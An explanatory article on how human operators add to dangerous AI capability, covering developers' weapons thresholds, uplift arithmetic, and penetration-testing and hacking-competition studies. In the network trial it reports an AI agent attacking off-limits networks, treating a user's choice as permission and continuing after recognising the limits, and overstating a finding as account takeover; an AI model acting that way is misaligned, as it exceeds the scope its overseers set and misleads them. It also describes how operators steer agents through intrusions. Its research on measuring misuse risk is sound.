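# Human operators who supply the skills that dangerous AI models lack

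## What does it mean for a person to supply what an AI lacks?

An AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude can help someone fix a washing machine that no longer drains, even if they couldn't have diagnosed the fault themselves. From a photograph and a description of the noise, the model can list the likely faults and explain how to check each one. The owner does everything else, including the physical work the model can't do. They drag the machine from the wall, take off the panel, see that the hose is clear and the pump isn't turning, discard the model's first guess, order a part, and return to the job on Saturday.

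An AI model's operator is the person who directs it towards a goal and acts on what it produces. People who study the misuse of AI worry that a model and its operator could together break into a company's network or make a biological weapon, even if neither could do so alone. If they are right, a safety test that examines only the model can miss the danger.

One common test is the autonomous run, in which evaluators give the model a goal and some software tools and then offer no further help. If the task has ten steps and the model stalls at the fourth, the run counts as a failure, and the evaluators never learn whether the model could have managed steps five to ten once an operator had done step four. The test can therefore understate what a person could do with the model's help. A written test can overstate it, since a model may answer every question about a procedure correctly while a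 person with those answers still botches the procedure. The model's score alone does not show which error has occurred.

### What the person brings

The claim depends on present AI models having different strengths and weaknesses from people. Models have an uneven capability profile (some writers prefer "jagged" or "spiky"), which means they are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. In biology, leading models outscore most specialists on written tests, yet they still rely largely on people to do the laboratory work. Their abilities also differ between whole fields. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models, OpenAI treated all three as highly capable in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but none reached the same grade for speeding up AI research.

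How much a human partner adds depends more on which tasks a model fails at than on how many. Some of these tasks are ones an ordinary adult does without much thought, such as opening a parcel or noticing that a machine has stopped. If models failed only at things people also fail at, a human partner would add little.

A person can bring at least six things: intent, planning, judgment of results, access and money, physical action, and persistence over weeks. Intent is the hardest human contribution to eliminate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the levels of ability the company would treat as a severe risk. At one of these levels, a model devises and carries out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", but somebody has still chosen that goal.

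An operator can supply both planning and persistence: breaking an aim into steps, deciding when to abandon a step, and returning after a failure to work out what to change. OpenAI calls the equivalent ability in a model "long-range autonomy" and lists it among the abilities it is still researching. It defines the term as carrying out a long sequence of actions towards serious harm without human direction. Where a model lacks this ability, an operator who keeps notes and doesn't give up can make up for much of it.

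A person with access or money can supply what a model cannot obtain by writing text, such as premises, equipment, a supplier willing to sell, or a working password. A person can also do the physical work. OpenAI's framework describes a model that would replace that work, one connected to laboratory equipment that completes the whole production of a biological threat by itself.

Almost anyone can supply a goal and do the physical work, but judgment is harder to supply because telling a good answer from a plausible bad one takes some knowledge of the subject. The operators who most need the model's help are usually the least able to check its answers. Much of the argument over which operators are dangerous concerns this problem.

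### Uplift, and compared with what

Uplift is how much having AI improves a person's performance. Researchers measure it by setting two similar groups the same task and giving only one of them the model. If 2 people in 100 succeed without AI and 6 in 100 succeed with it, the relative gain is threefold and the absolute gain is 4 percentage points. Reported alone, these figures give rather different impressions.

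The result then depends on the baseline, which is what the comparison group may use. In most experiments that is the internet without AI. AI companies use different baselines when they define dangerous levels of ability. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares help with new kinds of weapon against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

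Fixing the baseline in the past keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each model helps a little more than the last, and evaluators compare it only with its predecessor, every release looks harmless even as the total grows. However, a fixed baseline also credits a new model with help that people can already get elsewhere. Google accounts for this later, when it decides whether to release a model. It reasons that if rival models are about as capable and have few protections, one more release probably adds little risk.

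In research on uplift, a novice is generally a person with little or no training in the field of the task, and an expert has professional or doctoral-level skill in it, but studies and companies define the terms differently. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which excludes most of the public. Anthropic writes of people with basic technical backgrounds and gives an undergraduate STEM degree as its example. A civil engineer with no training in biology would seem to meet Anthropic's description but might not meet OpenAI's.

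### How the companies word their danger thresholds

These definitions matter outside the laboratory because AI companies have built them into their own rules. The rules set thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. For biological and chemical weapons, all three companies define their thresholds largely by whom the model helps and how much.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with |
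|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a new weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
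| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human intervention | Not stated in the threshold |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

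Anthropic and OpenAI sort people by training, while Google sorts them by resources. Google's category therefore includes a trained virologist working alone on a small budget as well as a beginner with the same budget. Google also writes that actors with this level of resources are likely to gain the most from a model's help with such weapons.

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold shows that "expert" is a relative term too. It concerns teams that might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities, who are already experts by most studies' definitions. Such a team could not recruit one of the perhaps few hundred specialists in the world it still needs. The threshold depends on whether a model could stand in for that specialist, from the design of the weapon through to its release, while the team supplies the money, the laboratory and a good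 deal of skill.

None of the six thresholds specifies how many people a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is fair and applies about as well to Anthropic's "significantly help" and Google's "uplift". Two evaluators could read the same trial results and disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold, without either making a mistake.

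Developers sort thresholds by the kind of person helped mainly in their rules for biological and chemical weapons, perhaps because the need for training and equipment has long kept most people away from such weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and does not specify a class of user. Google still uses the word "uplift" for cyberattacks but does not specify who receives it.

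Two of the three companies revised their frameworks in 2026. Google added its tracked level on 17 April to catch risks that arise below the critical level. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The most relevant change came on 26 May, when Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of changes (2026). The earlier wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but on its face the new text is narrower, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

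OpenAI's current thresholds date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union, but kept the 2025 framework as the foundation. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. The company was still grading new models against the framework in September.

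Anthropic and OpenAI judge that their models have already passed the lower biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. It rates the model as able to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. Anthropic also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold. OpenAI has treated even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model as High in the same field. These ratings describe what a model could do for a willing operator if nothing stopped it. They are not forecasts of attacks, because both companies sell the models with safeguards meant to block that help.

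### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone disputes that a person and a model can do more together than apart. The disagreement is about which people this is true of, on which tasks, and for how long.

Some people expect the first danger to come from experts using AI, because experts need the least help and can tell when the model is wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended or how much the model had helped them.

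Others think novices are the larger danger. People with a basic technical education vastly outnumber specialists, so a small rise in each novice's chance of success might lead to more attacks than a large rise in the chances of a few hundred experts.

A more sceptical view holds that a lack of hands-on skill still blocks both groups. Wet lab work (handling living cells, liquids and equipment) depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A model that communicates in text may teach it poorly, and experts who take up an unfamiliar technique have to learn it like anyone else. The argument applies much less to hacking, where most of the work already happens on a computer.

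The remaining position is that AI models will need human operators only temporarily. The best evidence for it comes from cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model the company had placed at its Critical level for hacking. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). By OpenAI's account, Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unreported flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them "without a person guiding each step". A human operator therefore has to supply much less of the planning and judgment, but somebody still has to provide the tools and access and, in a case of misuse, the intent. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage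 themselves, even if no person wanted it.

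## How can a person and a model succeed together where each fails alone?

Most harmful projects have several stages, and failure at any one of them makes the whole project fail. If the stages don't affect one another, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Someone with a 90% chance at each of four stages has a 66% chance of getting through all four, but if one of those chances drops to 5%, the total falls below 4%. This is why an operator with one serious weakness and a model with different weaknesses can each be nearly hopeless alone but have a fair chance together.

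Economists have reasoned this way since 1993, when Michael Kremer published his O-ring model of production, in which one failed step ruins the product. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), concluded from it that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Researchers who estimate the risks of AI misuse use a similar structure. In the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers start with attackers who use little or no AI, give each required step of an attack a probability of success, and then ask experts how much AI would change the figures.

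### A worked example

The table uses invented figures for a project with four stages. Technical knowledge means knowing what each step requires, and adaptation means working out what to change after something goes wrong. The skilled operator has manual skill and good judgment but doesn't know the field.

| Who attempts the project | Planning | Technical knowledge | Execution | Adaptation | All four |
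|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled operator alone | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0196 |
| Model alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| Skilled operator with model | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.353 |
| The same pair, using the model's knowledge half the time | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.186 |
| Novice alone | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Novice with model | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0108 |

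The skilled operator alone succeeds about once in 50 attempts, and the model alone about once in 250. When each stage goes to whichever of them is better at it, the pair succeeds more than once in three attempts. Neither has improved at any stage, but the model now handles the one stage where the operator is weak, and the operator handles the three where the model is weak.

That result assumes the operator always uses what the model knows. In experiments, people often don't use a model's best answers. If this operator uses them only half the time, the pair's chance of passing the knowledge stage falls to 0.475, midway between 0.9 and 0.05, and its overall chance of success falls to 0.186.

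With the model, the novice's chance of success rises 27-fold but by only about 1 percentage point, while the skilled operator's rises 18-fold and by 33 points. Supplying the knowledge multiplies either person's chance by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05), and the novice gains a further factor of 1.5 at adaptation, where the model is slightly better than they are. The multiples depend only on the stages the model takes over, because each person's skill at the other stages cancels out of the ratio. A large relative gain therefore doesn't mean that anyone is close to succeeding. How much the novice's 1 point matters depends partly on how many novices might try.

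Autor's conclusion holds in this example too. If the skilled operator practises and raises their execution from 0.7 to 0.8, their overall chance of success rises by about 0.3 percentage points without the model and 5 points with it. A model that supplies knowledge therefore gives an attacker more reason to acquire practical skill.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

Real stages affect one another. People who are skilled at one stage tend to be skilled at others, which raises the true success rate above the product of the averages. Suppose the figures of 0.7 for execution and adaptation are averages for a group, half of whom manage 0.9 at both stages and half 0.5 at both. Multiplying the averages gives 0.49, but the group's true success rate across both stages is 0.53. Hidden errors lower the true rate, since a flaw in the plan may do no visible harm until somebody tries to carry it out.

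One remedy is to estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the previous step succeeded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asks experts for such estimates at each step of a cyberattack. These estimates capture the link between neighbouring steps, but they could miss an early mistake that causes a failure near the end.

The example also assumes that each stage goes to the right partner. At the knowledge stage the model is wrong one time in ten, and an operator who scores 0.05 there will rarely notice the error and may learn of it only when the execution fails. They might then blame their own technique and spend a month practising it instead of correcting the error.

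Even an operator who knows whether they or the model would do better at each stage may not switch every time. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, modelled how a firm would divide a sequence of production steps between people and AI at the lowest cost. They found that giving AI a step that people do better can lower the total cost when AI also does the steps before and after it. This fits existing patterns of automation, in which AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. Although the study is about firms, an attacker who is short of time could easily let a model continue through a stage they would have handled better themselves.

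Retries raise the operator's chance of success. The novice in the table has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at execution, but over five independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 0.41, which raises the overall chance from about 1% to over 4%. To benefit, the novice has to notice that an attempt has failed and have the materials for another. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons, because someone who has misread the instructions will probably fail all five times.

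If neither the person nor the model can do a stage at all, retrying does not help. The pair's overall chance of success can never exceed its chance at the weakest stage, so if that is zero, help with other stages does not improve the pair's chances. Sceptics who stress the difficulty of laboratory work are in effect putting the chance of success at the execution stage at or near zero, with or without a model.

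### Do pairs beat their better member?

In experiments, pairs often fail to get the best of both partners, contrary to the assumption behind the table. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

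The result depended on which partner was stronger. The pair beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than if they had accepted all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The reviewers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, novices would struggle to get the best out of a model that knows more than they do.

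The review is only indirect evidence about misuse. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In most of these, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person made the final decision, so there were no separate stages to divide between them. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

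The review also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, which are the tasks at issue here. If a project needs physical work that the model can't do, the operator can't step aside and let the model finish. The more useful figure is then the gain over a person working without AI, which was fairly large.

The 2024 review is dated, because most of the systems in it were not generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. A re-analysis of the review's 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found tentative signs that pairs did better when participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people had this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Such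 feedback is easy to get when a program either runs or crashes, but much scarcer when a result takes weeks to appear.

Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, pairs did 0.35 worse than the better partner alone, or 0.20 worse when the outlying experiments were excluded.

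Pairs did relatively better when the partners handled different parts of the work, as expected from the stage arithmetic. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this finding as a hypothesis for future experiments.

The best evidence that a person and a model can do better together than either alone comes from a study of people talking with chatbots. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older chatbots. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an average of 24 percentage points, to above GPT-4o's own score. Even working with Llama raised them by 16 points. People also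 improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an experiment in which people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice captured only 21–38% of the gain available from always choosing the right partner. An operator can question a chatbot and push back, so the conversational result is probably the closer match to misuse, although a quiz is very different from a project that lasts months. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill at working with AI was unrelated to how well they did alone, so an expert in the subject may still be a mediocre operator.

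Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a person and a model can outperform either one alone only if each is better at some part of the task and each part goes to the partner who does it better. It also helps if the two make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. A novice who has learned the subject from the model loses much of this advantage because they have also learned its mistakes.

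### How freestyle chess ended

Chess players have tested such pairs in public for years. In freestyle chess, competitors may use any help they like, including chess engines (programs that calculate the best moves). Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a major freestyle tournament in 2005 with three ordinary computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of the grandmasters they beat had ratings about 1,000 points higher and powerful computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill at directing their machines. He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had proved superior to a strong computer alone (quoted in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*).

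One tournament is weak evidence for such a general lesson. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to grade moves from eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and from games that computers played alone. The freestyle teams chose the engine's preferred move more often than the computers did, but their errors were no smaller on average.

By 2014 the pairs had a modest lead over engines playing alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported on the first 18 of 29 rounds of a tournament he was directing. Pairs had won 24 games against lone engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. They played white in 20 of the wins, and Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in the opening. People could also compare several engines and choose between moves the engines rated equally, but they slowed their teams down and made operating mistakes.

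Three years later, human-engine pairs had almost lost their lead over engines playing alone. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion among players at a 2017 tournament, the player Ozymandias still thought that a pair played better than an engine but called the gap at the top "negligible". Another player warned that mouse slips and lost connections would now decide the results.

Wins have since become rare in correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move and may also use engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts one win in the 120 games of the world final that ended in 2022, excluding those due to a clerical slip and one player's apparent forfeits. The final's winner, Edwards (2023), recalled in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* earlier victories that came from research beyond the engines' reach, and wrote that stronger engines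 had since made such wins very hard to find. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one of the players. Ten people shared the title.

The games against engines alone suggest that the human contribution shrank to very little in just over a decade. The draws are weaker evidence of this, because both sides had a person and an engine, and perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw anyway.

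But chess consists almost entirely of choosing moves. The only physical task is entering them, and people sometimes made mistakes doing so. A project with a hard physical stage could turn out differently. If the model in the worked example improved to 0.9 at planning and adaptation, the skilled operator would only need to handle execution. The model alone would still succeed less than 4% of the time, while the pair would succeed 51% of the time.

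## What do people add when they attack networks with AI?

Breaking into a company's network takes several stages, and nearly all the work happens on a computer, so researchers can give the same task to people, to a model, and to people using that model. They usually do this through penetration testing, in which an organisation lets specialists attack its systems within agreed limits to find weaknesses before criminals do.

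Earlier comparisons mostly tested people and AI agents separately. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten professionals and several autonomous agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent outscored nine of the ten professionals, but the study did not measure how well the professionals could have done with the agent's help.

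### The same network, with and without AI

In November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues reported a trial in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, matched them by experience into 20 pairs, and gave an AI model to one randomly chosen person in each pair. None was a novice, as 26 had at least a sustained record of independent testing and the two least experienced had worked on practical projects.

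Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network, starting with only one address and the limits of what they were allowed to attack. The network had an outer zone that anyone on the internet could reach and three internal networks behind a firewall. To reach the internal networks, a participant first had to take control of something in the outer zone.

Participants with AI used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself, with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash as the underlying model. The other participants could not use any language model. Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent and model autonomously on the same network.

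Experts checked the evidence for every weakness participants reported. They gave each valid finding from 1 point, for information of no demonstrated importance, to 8 points, for complete control of a system. A participant's score is the sum of these points.

| Measure | People without AI | People with AI | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
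| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got results inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Median number of actions outside the permitted limits | 0 | 5.5 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher and reported more findings. Serious weaknesses, worth 5 or 8 points each, accounted for 78% of the gap in mean scores, so the model did more than add minor findings to the reports.

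Access to the internal network matters more for judging danger, because organisations usually keep what attackers want there. AI raised the share of people who got results there from 15% to 65%. If AI had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, according to an exact test that ignores the matching.

The model seems to have helped people get into the network more than it helped them once inside. Those who got in with AI had findings on an average of 7.8 systems, compared with 8.0 for those who got in without it. However, only three people got in without AI, and they were probably unusually skilled.

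### How far the trial supports pairing

This is the most direct evidence so far that a person and a model can succeed together where each usually fails alone. Most people failed to get into the network without the model, the model failed without a person, and most pairs succeeded. Experiments with quizzes or medical diagnoses can't show this, because either partner could do the whole task alone.

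Working alone, the model gained a foothold in the outer zone, as all 40 participants did, and its score of 76 was higher than the average pair's. Adding a person therefore did not improve the score, which fits the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that pairs tend to do worse than their better member would alone. But a long list of flaws in the outer zone is of little use to an attacker who wants the payroll database.

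The comparison's weak point is that the model had only one autonomous run. Seven of the 20 pairs also failed to get inside, so if the model alone had the same 65% chance of success, a single run would still fail about one time in three. More runs would have been cheap, since the average participant's use of the model cost about 5% of their pay of CNY 1,000 (roughly $150). At that rate, 19 more runs would have cost less than one more participant.

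The agent's harness may also have contributed as much to its failure as the model did. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps in sequence. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three harnesses. It outscored half of the professionals in a harness they had built for penetration testing, two of them in OpenAI's general coding agent, and none in an older security harness. Claude Code is also a general coding agent, and a specialised harness might have supplied some of the direction that people gave in the trial.

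The choice of model also limits the result. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that, in DeepSeek's own comparison, V4.1-Flash beat every rival with a listed score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, but had clear gaps elsewhere. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it could do authorised testing without frequent interruptions on safety grounds. A stronger model might need less direction, and one with stricter safeguards might refuse more of the work.

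### What people told the model

The comparison with the model alone is limited, so the records of what people did during the attacks are important evidence. All 20 participants with AI began by giving the model the whole task, including its aims and limits. They then intervened between 8 and 182 times each, with a median of 44, or about once every 11 minutes.

Two security experts sorted all 1,131 interventions into six types, and an intervention could belong to more than one. They also recorded whether the model then changed its line of attack, by switching to a new one or adding one.

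| Type | What the person did | Number | Share of interventions | Line of attack then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Chose a target, method, priority or next step | 544 | 48% | 45% |
| Restrict | Set limits, or stopped the model | 243 | 21% | 46% |
| Inform | Supplied observations, results or background | 196 | 17% | 26% |
| Approve | Accepted a proposal or let work continue | 193 | 17% | 16% |
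| Check | Asked for an explanation, an update or verification | 146 | 13% | 18% |
| Correct | Pointed out an error | 40 | 4% | 20% |

In just over half of the interventions, the person was replying to a model that had stopped to wait for them. In these replies, people steered the model about twice as often as they approved its proposals. People restricted the model in 39% of unprompted interventions, compared with 7% of replies.

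The largest share of human interventions, 31%, came while people were trying to extend an attack from systems or accounts they already controlled. Another 21% came while they were first gathering information, and 18% while they were preparing reports. This fits the overall results, since the autonomous run failed when it tried to move inwards from the outer zone.

Two-thirds of all interventions left the line of attack unchanged, but some of the others mattered a great deal. In the autonomous run, the model kept working on one web application and found many real weaknesses but no way in. One participant's model stalled on the same application until the participant sent it to a different one, and from there it got into the internal network.

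Persistence mattered too. In one session, the model reported that it had run out of options, but the participant asked for a broader search, and the model then gained another foothold and reached internal systems. In another session, the participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A third participant could tell from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the model to find out why. The model found the problem and eventually took full control of an internal machine.

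*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, describes an agent investigating a real security incident. The agent spent an hour and about 500 actions on the three locations investigators had given it. A person who had watched it fail searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. In separate lab tests, agents solved nine of ten challenges when given a specific target. They solved fewer when they had to choose among many targets, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. These agents used models from 2025, and Wiz Research and Irregular expected later ones to improve.

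The participants mostly contributed planning and persistence. They judged results less than one might expect from experienced testers. Only 40 interventions corrected an error, yet the experts who checked the reports rejected a quarter of the findings submitted by people with AI, compared with about a fifth of those submitted without it. Some rejected findings repeated others, and some made claims that the evidence didn't support. In one report, the model described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, which nobody had demonstrated.

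Participants who intervened more often tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match). The interventions may not have caused the higher scores, because someone who gets further into a network has more decisions to make. Of two participants who used the model about equally, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third scored 126 with only 27 interventions but used the model about three times as heavily, which suggests that heavier use of the model can sometimes replace human attention.

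### What the model's users missed

The participants and the AI influenced each other. Of the 13 participants who got into the network with AI, 12 entered through the same web application. Two of the three who got in without AI used a network gateway instead. Only one participant with AI had the model try the gateway, and the attempt failed.

Participants with AI together found 104 distinct weaknesses. Those without AI found 62, including 16 that nobody with AI reported, 11 of them serious. The highest individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. AI therefore raised the typical result much more than the best one, and it drew people towards the same routes.

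The best human team also beat the best AI team in a much larger contest, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. The teams chose whether to use AI, so their results can't show how much it helped. For estimating risk, the best unaided attackers are also a poor guide to what AI does for everyone else.

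### Where practitioners still step in

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people who had done penetration testing, of whom 159 had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Of those 159 users, 87% said the tools still needed some human intervention, including 69% who stepped in at key decision points rather than continuously. Three-quarters of the users did substantial checking before they built on a model's output.

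Only 38% of those who answered thought a model could extend an attack by itself or with limited checking, and 37% thought it could verify results that way. Slightly more, 44%, thought it could analyse weaknesses and choose a direction of attack. The low figure for extending an attack matches the trial, where people intervened most at that stage.

Even if a model could carry out the whole technical job alone, 85% of respondents would still keep a person involved. About two-thirds of this group cited controlling risk and staying within safe limits as a reason, just over half cited checking results, and 41% cited decisions about the attack or understanding of the target. Criminals have much less reason to care about damage or permission, so the 85% figure is a poor guide to how often a real attack would need a person.

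The survey is also limited because its respondents were volunteers and 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available tools and rules may differ from those elsewhere.

### Attacks beyond the agreed limits

People with AI were much more likely to attack targets without permission. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI. The group with AI took 505 such actions and the group without it took 8, but four participants accounted for 87% of the 505. Even excluding those four and their matched partners, 11 of the 16 people with AI attacked a target without permission, compared with two of the 16 without AI.

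The model initiated some of these actions. In one session, the participant asked it to test connections to two permitted networks, and it also found and tested a third. In another, it offered an off-limits network among several options, and the participant chose that network. The model treated the choice as permission and continued even after recognising that the original limits excluded the network.

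The model working alone took 73 such actions, and 16 of the 20 pairs took fewer, so most people seem to have restrained it somewhat. But one instruction can set off a long series of actions across several targets, and it is hard for anyone to watch them all. Yu and colleagues recommend technical controls that block forbidden targets, because neither written instructions nor human supervision proved reliable.

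A criminal would have no agreed limits to break and might welcome the extra reach. But each unplanned target gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, and it may belong to an organisation the attacker never meant to harm. The trial did not score participants on avoiding detection, so it can't show how much unplanned targets would hinder a real attack.

### People and agents in a hacking competition

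People added much less in a live competition on a university campus. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors, mostly undergraduates, over 24 hours. The study later appeared at a security conference as *From assistance to autonomy*. Competitors solved puzzles by finding a secret piece of text hidden in each one. There were 17 new puzzles, worth 7,700 points in total. Participants could consult a chat assistant that ran on Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5, and 38 of them exchanged 2,299 messages with it.

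Before the event, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but participants most often pasted in a whole puzzle and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported back within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. A puzzle author who reviewed some of the sessions thought people were often just passing text between the assistant and the computer.

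The more successful participants gave the assistant ideas or evidence, such as a hypothesis, an error message or the observation that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Participants with more experience of using AI on security problems succeeded at 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with little or none. However, participants reported their own experience, and the more experienced ones may have been better at the puzzles anyway.

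Tang and colleagues also ran four autonomous agents on the same puzzles, each with three different models and up to three attempts per puzzle. The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. With the weakest model, the same agent scored 1,100 points.

The agent's developers then worked with it on the five puzzles it had failed. Together they solved two more, which raised the total to 5,700 and would have won the competition. On one of these puzzles, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at the code more broadly, while the agent did the rest of the work.

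This result gives some support to the idea that pairing helps, but it is much weaker evidence than the network trial. The developers knew their agent well, already knew which puzzles it had failed, and gave it further attempts. Nobody tested whether the agent would have solved the two puzzles with extra time and no help.

The task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Each competition puzzle had a target and an unmistakable sign of success, so the students had little need to decide where to look next or whether a result mattered. Participants in the network trial had to make those decisions for eight hours. They also had an agent that ran its own commands, which left them free to direct it, while many of the students were busy running commands for a chatbot.

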